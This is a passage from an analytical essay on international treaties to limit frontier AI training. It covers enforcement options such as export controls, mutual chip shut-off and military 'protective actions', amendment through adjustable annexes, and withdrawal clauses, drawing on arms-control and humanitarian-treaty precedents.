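Publicizing a violation takes little effort, but it may matter more than that suggests. Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless hardware lets states stop each other's chips. A good reputation is worth most to a country that wants to keep trading and signing agreements, and would be worth much less to a government that expected its new AI to make it independent of everyone else.

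Suspending a violator's rights under the treaty has the same limit. Syria's loss of its vote in the chemical weapons organisation did not make the Assad government comply. Parties to an AI treaty would have more leverage over a violator if membership brought benefits they could withdraw, such as access to chips or advanced models.

Chip export controls are the trade measure that affects AI most directly. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and Japan and the Netherlands later restricted equipment too. Nvidia designed slower chips that it could still sell to China, and smugglers brought in some of the restricted ones. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, which is more powerful than those slower chips, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter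 of the revenue.

That record makes export controls an awkward penalty for breaking a treaty. A state that already has a million chips can break out with those, even if it can't buy more. The United States also cannot threaten to withhold chips it already refuses to sell. It could offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese compliance and restore them after a breach, but that would mean sending chips to the country whose breakout it fears. The controls would work better against states outside the treaty that have few chips, which is mainly how Scher and colleagues propose to use them.

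The Security Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Council imposed an almost complete trade embargo four days later. The sanctions lasted nearly thirteen years and caused great hardship to ordinary Iraqis. The Council could conceivably respond the same way to a small country that tried to build superintelligence. Referring the United States or China to the Council would do little more than record the accusation, because either country could veto sanctions.

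Mutual shut-off would avoid both the veto and the wait. Finke describes a proposal in which the parties jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any one of them could halt development by withholding its key. For example, chips might need a new digital permit every week, signed by both Washington and Beijing. If inspectors lost access to a data centre on Monday, its chips would stop by the following Monday. A three-day run could still finish in that time, so the permits would have to expire sooner.

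Of all these responses, mutual shut-off comes closest to solving the breakout problem, because it could take effect before the forbidden run ended. But a government could also withhold its key during a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs, and a hacker who stole one could stop hospitals' AI across a continent. Neither power is likely to give the other that control soon. The hardware is not ready either, and a shut-off would not affect chips made secretly without the lock.

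### Protective actions

MIRI's draft treaty, published with If Anyone Builds It, would allow force as a last resort. These "protective actions" include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A party could act on credible evidence that any state or other actor was building superintelligence or about to start, whether or not that state had joined the treaty.

Except in emergencies, a state would have to try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council before attacking. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker could not use it to take territory or change a government. The attacker would also have to publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions for stopping. The other parties would promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression.

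A state can launch the attack without international approval, but the treaty's council reviews it afterwards and can penalise an attacker that acted improperly. This saves time, which may be essential if a training run takes only days, but it leaves the first judgement to a single government. In 2003 the United States trusted its own intelligence on Iraqi weapons over the inspectors' findings and was wrong. Evidence of a hidden training run could be much harder to judge than evidence of a nuclear programme.

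The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not obviously one. Many governments also reject the use of force against a threat that is not imminent. The Charter prevails over other treaties, so the parties could not give themselves a wider right to use force. A state that never joined would not have consented to the use of force against it.

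Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and Iraq went on to build a larger, secret programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without killing anyone, but Iran later installed many more. The bombing of Iran in 2025 wrecked more centrifuges, but inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium. Similarly, a strike on a data centre could destroy the hardware but not the model if somebody had already copied it elsewhere.

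The draft's commentary compares the danger of a single superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. If the comparison is right, even a very risky strike could be justified. But a president who thought the danger was smaller would not bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country to stop a training run, and that country would know it. Force is therefore a plausible threat mainly against weaker states. Between the United States and China, the most credible threat is to resume training.

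## Amending a treaty and leaving it

Unless another party has broken the treaty first, a state can lawfully resume large training runs only if the parties raise the limit or the state leaves. Most treaties cover amendment and withdrawal in their last few articles, which can go unused for decades. Parties to an AI treaty would probably use them within a few years.

### Why a fixed text ages quickly

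The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Many treaties hold a review conference every five years. If the trend continued, the record capacity would grow about 380-fold between conferences.

In August 2024, the largest site had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. After 28 months of such growth, the largest site could finish the same run in less than two days. Better training methods also make the limit less effective over time.

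Definitions become outdated too. A treaty written in 2022 would probably have covered only a model's initial training, but developers have since improved models a great deal through post-training and by letting them compute for longer before they answer. A limit can also become too strict. If researchers learned to control much larger models, an old threshold would needlessly keep useful medical systems off the market.

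### Four ways to keep up

Ordinary amendment is slow and can leave parties bound by different rules. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment does not bind a party that does not accept it. When the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened their landmine rules in 1996, some never accepted the new version, so the old rules still apply to them. A limit on AI training could hardly work if China had one limit and the United States another.

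Negotiators can instead write a framework treaty and add protocols later. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer committed states mainly to research and imposed no binding cuts. The Montreal Protocol added those two years later. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has the same structure.

A faster method is to put the details in an **annex that the parties can change by vote**. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can speed up the timetable for phasing out chemicals it already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it. In 1990 the parties used this procedure to replace a planned 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, with more time for developing countries.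 Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each state must ratify.

**Review conferences** let states discuss problems and sometimes agree on how to interpret a treaty, but they rarely have the power to change it. At the 2015 and 2022 review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states could not even agree on a final document.

An **expiry date** forces governments to decide whether they still want the treaty. It also lets either government in a two-party treaty end it by doing nothing.

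A compute threshold belongs in an annex. The main text would state the purpose, and a council would review the threshold at least once a year. The United States and China would be unlikely to join if other countries could outvote them, so a valid majority would have to include both. Negotiators might also make the threshold easier to lower than to raise, because the council could correct one that was too low the following year, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it.

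By contrast, a ban on weapons designed to pick victims by ethnicity should be permanent and hard to amend, because it depends on a weapon's purpose, which changes much less than its technology. States could consider new kinds of weapon at review conferences and add protocols for them. An annex would still be useful for technical matters such as what a drone's logs must record.

### Two kinds of exit clause

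The Geneva Conventions allow any state to leave on one year's notice, without giving a reason. But if a state gives notice while it is at war, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until peace has been concluded and the people the Conventions protect have been released and sent home. Most arms control treaties, by contrast, let a state leave in such an emergency, when "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

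| Treaty | Notice | Reason required | Can a state at war leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | 1 year | None | Only after peace and repatriation |
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | Supreme interests | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Supreme interests | Yes |
| Landmine ban (1997) | 6 months | A full explanation | Only after the conflict |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Supreme interests | Yes |
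| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | 12 months | Supreme interests | Only after the conflict |

The difference follows from what each treaty protects. Prisoners need the Third Convention during a war, but that is also when a government that has given up a weapon may want it back. Such a government might never have joined a weapons treaty that it could not leave.

The Geneva clause has a small gap. It refers to notice given during a conflict, so a state could conceivably give notice in peacetime, go to war ten months later and claim to be free of the Conventions two months after that. The ICRC's *Article 62* (2017), a commentary on the clause, argues that this would defeat the clause's purpose. The 1977 Protocols closed the gap by making the rule depend on whether the state is at war when its withdrawal would take effect. Nobody has tested the point, because no state has left the 1949 Conventions.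 Leaving would achieve little, since the great majority of their rules bind states as customary law anyway.

### When the treaty does not mention exit

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies default rules, three of which matter here:

- **Article 54.** A state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.
- **Article 56.** If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may not leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then it must give at least twelve months' notice.
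- **Article 62.** A fundamental change of circumstances can justify leaving, but only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

The rules on leaving a treaty are strict in practice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN replied that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed, and North Korea is still a party. The same year, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that changed circumstances allowed it to end a treaty on Danube dams, even though Hungary had signed the treaty under a communist system that had since collapsed.

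Finke thinks Article 62 might apply to an AI treaty if a non-member gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That argument would probably fail, because this possibility is already foreseen in the current proposals. A government that wants the option to leave for that reason should insist on a clause that allows it.

### How states have left

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended the notice that June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution, and argued that it had only one day of notice left to serve. Finke notes that many parties do not recognise the withdrawal, but their objection has not brought inspectors back.

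A state can invoke a supreme-interests clause even if no other party has done wrong. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles, because it wanted protection from terrorists and "rogue states". In February 2019 it gave six months' notice that it would leave the INF Treaty, for the more conventional reason that it objected to Russia's new cruise missile. President Trump had also complained that the treaty did not bind China. The American military evidently used the notice period to prepare, because sixteen days after it ended they tested a ground-launched missile of a kind the treaty had banned.

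New START expired in February 2026, so neither government had to give notice or reasons for ending it. The treaty allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Trump told a reporter that Russia's offer to keep to the limits for another year sounded like a good idea, but he let the deadline pass. On the day the treaty expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", the Arms Control Association reported. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) mentions reports that the two sides agreed to keep talking.

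The most recent departures are from humanitarian treaties. Lithuania left the cluster munitions ban on 6 March 2025. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania's effective withdrawal from the Convention* (2025) describes this as the first withdrawal from any multilateral treaty that prohibits a whole class of weapons. Opanasenko's *Lithuania withdraws from the Convention on the Prohibition of Cluster Munitions* (2025) reports that Lithuania wanted every available means of deterring Russia, which was using the weapons in Ukraine.

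Five countries then left the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025 and Finland in January 2026. Poland followed on 20 February (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had cited growing threats to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus (Liang, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, 2025). Finland referred to its defence needs in a "deteriorated security environment" (Finnish Foreign Ministry, *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025).

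Ukraine could not leave as the other five states did, because the treaty does not release a state at war. In July 2025 Ukraine declared the treaty suspended instead. According to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they expressed only "regret" over the five lawful exits. New Zealand and four Latin American countries thought that expression of regret too weak.

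Ukraine's position may have encouraged its neighbours to leave early. A clause that prevents states from withdrawing during a war gives a threatened government a reason to leave while it is still at peace. A ban on autonomous weapons with the same clause could lose the same members, since Russia's neighbours have the strongest reasons to want such weapons.

### When limits on frontier AI should end

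A state may want to leave a treaty even though the danger remains, or the parties may want to relax its limits because the danger has passed. Treaties deal almost entirely with the first case. None of the treaties Finke surveys, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, defines what would count as achieving its purpose. Finke therefore asks what could justify raising a compute limit, assuming that China and the NATO countries have joined but some weaker AI powers have not.

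He judges each condition by four criteria. It should accurately reflect whether the risk has fallen, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper. Everyone should be able to verify that it has been met. It should leave states enough sovereignty that they prefer keeping the agreement to breaking it, and it should have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. His ratings are:

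| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; all parties must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Few or no AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
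| Safety research and society are ready | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body specifies the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Some of these ratings look generous. An absence of incidents gets "medium" for accuracy, but Finke doubts that a quiet period with limited models shows that unlimited ones would be safe. Someone who wants to keep the limit could also cause incidents deliberately. If a joint global project can't go ahead without a particular country, that country can keep the limit in force by staying out.

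Readiness would be the most accurate basis for relaxing a treaty, but nobody has a reliable test for it. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system. None of them got such answers to all ten test questions, but several people did so within five days in a challenge open to the public. Parties that had relaxed a treaty after the first result would have acted too soon.

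Finke therefore recommends imposing the limit at once and deciding the conditions for lifting it later. The limit would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out those conditions, which would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Meanwhile, a state could withdraw over extraordinary events on four months' notice. Finke borrows the idea of deciding later from the ozone framework, although the ozone negotiators postponed the restrictions themselves.

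A temporary limit is a sensible way to begin without a scientific consensus, but its deadline favours whoever wants the limit to end. If an extension needs agreement, a government can end the treaty by refusing, much as New START ended. The NPT reduced this risk by requiring a conference after 25 years to choose, by majority, between extending the treaty indefinitely and extending it for fixed periods. Expiry was not an option, and in 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent. An AI treaty could similarly keep its limit until the parties agreed on something better, though fewer governments might then sign it.

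### Whether four months is the right notice

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons for exit clauses with long notice periods. The right to leave protects a state from changes it cannot control, and the long notice period discourages other states from leaving suddenly to gain an advantage. An exit clause in an AI treaty has to serve both purposes.

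Finke mainly considers the case where a country outside the treaty has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. He wants members to be free to train again before that country overtakes them, so he recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the fastest construction so far. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied 86 agreements, and four months is at the 28th percentile of their notice periods, so most of them require longer.

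xAI's Colossus in Memphis holds the record for construction speed. Elon Musk said his company built it, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days (Fortune, 2024), but xAI started with a disused Electrolux factory, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The company's second Memphis site took six months to reach 200 megawatts, while large sites built by its competitors took around 15 months. For gigawatt sites, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days to fit out a building after the roof is on.

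Suppose an outsider matches xAI's record construction time and then trains for 29 days, finishing a run of 10²⁶ operations on day 151. A member that gives notice on the first day of construction can start training on about day 122 and, with the same number of chips, finish at the same time as the outsider. If the member spots the site two months late, it cannot start until about day 183, and even with ten times as many chips it would finish about five weeks after the outsider. A four-month notice period is therefore just short enough against the fastest known builder if members spot the site at once, and it leaves plenty of time against a more typical builder.

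The calculation also depends on a high limit. Finke assumes one at roughly the scale of a large American data centre, although he takes the general method from Scher and colleagues, whose limit is only 10²⁴ operations. At that lower limit, an outsider could install the few hundred chips needed in an existing building and finish the run within the four months.

The second purpose, protecting members from each other, calls for a longer notice period. If the United States gave notice, its chips would already be installed and it would not need to build anything. China would have four months to respond, which is too short to build a gigawatt site. A year's notice would be fairer to China but would keep both countries bound by the treaty for longer while an outsider caught up.

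No single notice period can solve both problems, but an adjustable annex could reduce the conflict. If inspectors confirmed that an outsider was about to exceed the limit, the council could raise it for all members within days, so no member would have to leave to keep up. Withdrawal for other reasons could then require a year's notice. The parties could also keep inspectors in a departing state's data centres for a time after it left. The Energy Charter Treaty is a precedent for obligations that outlast membership, as it protects existing foreign investments in energy for 20 years after a country withdraws.
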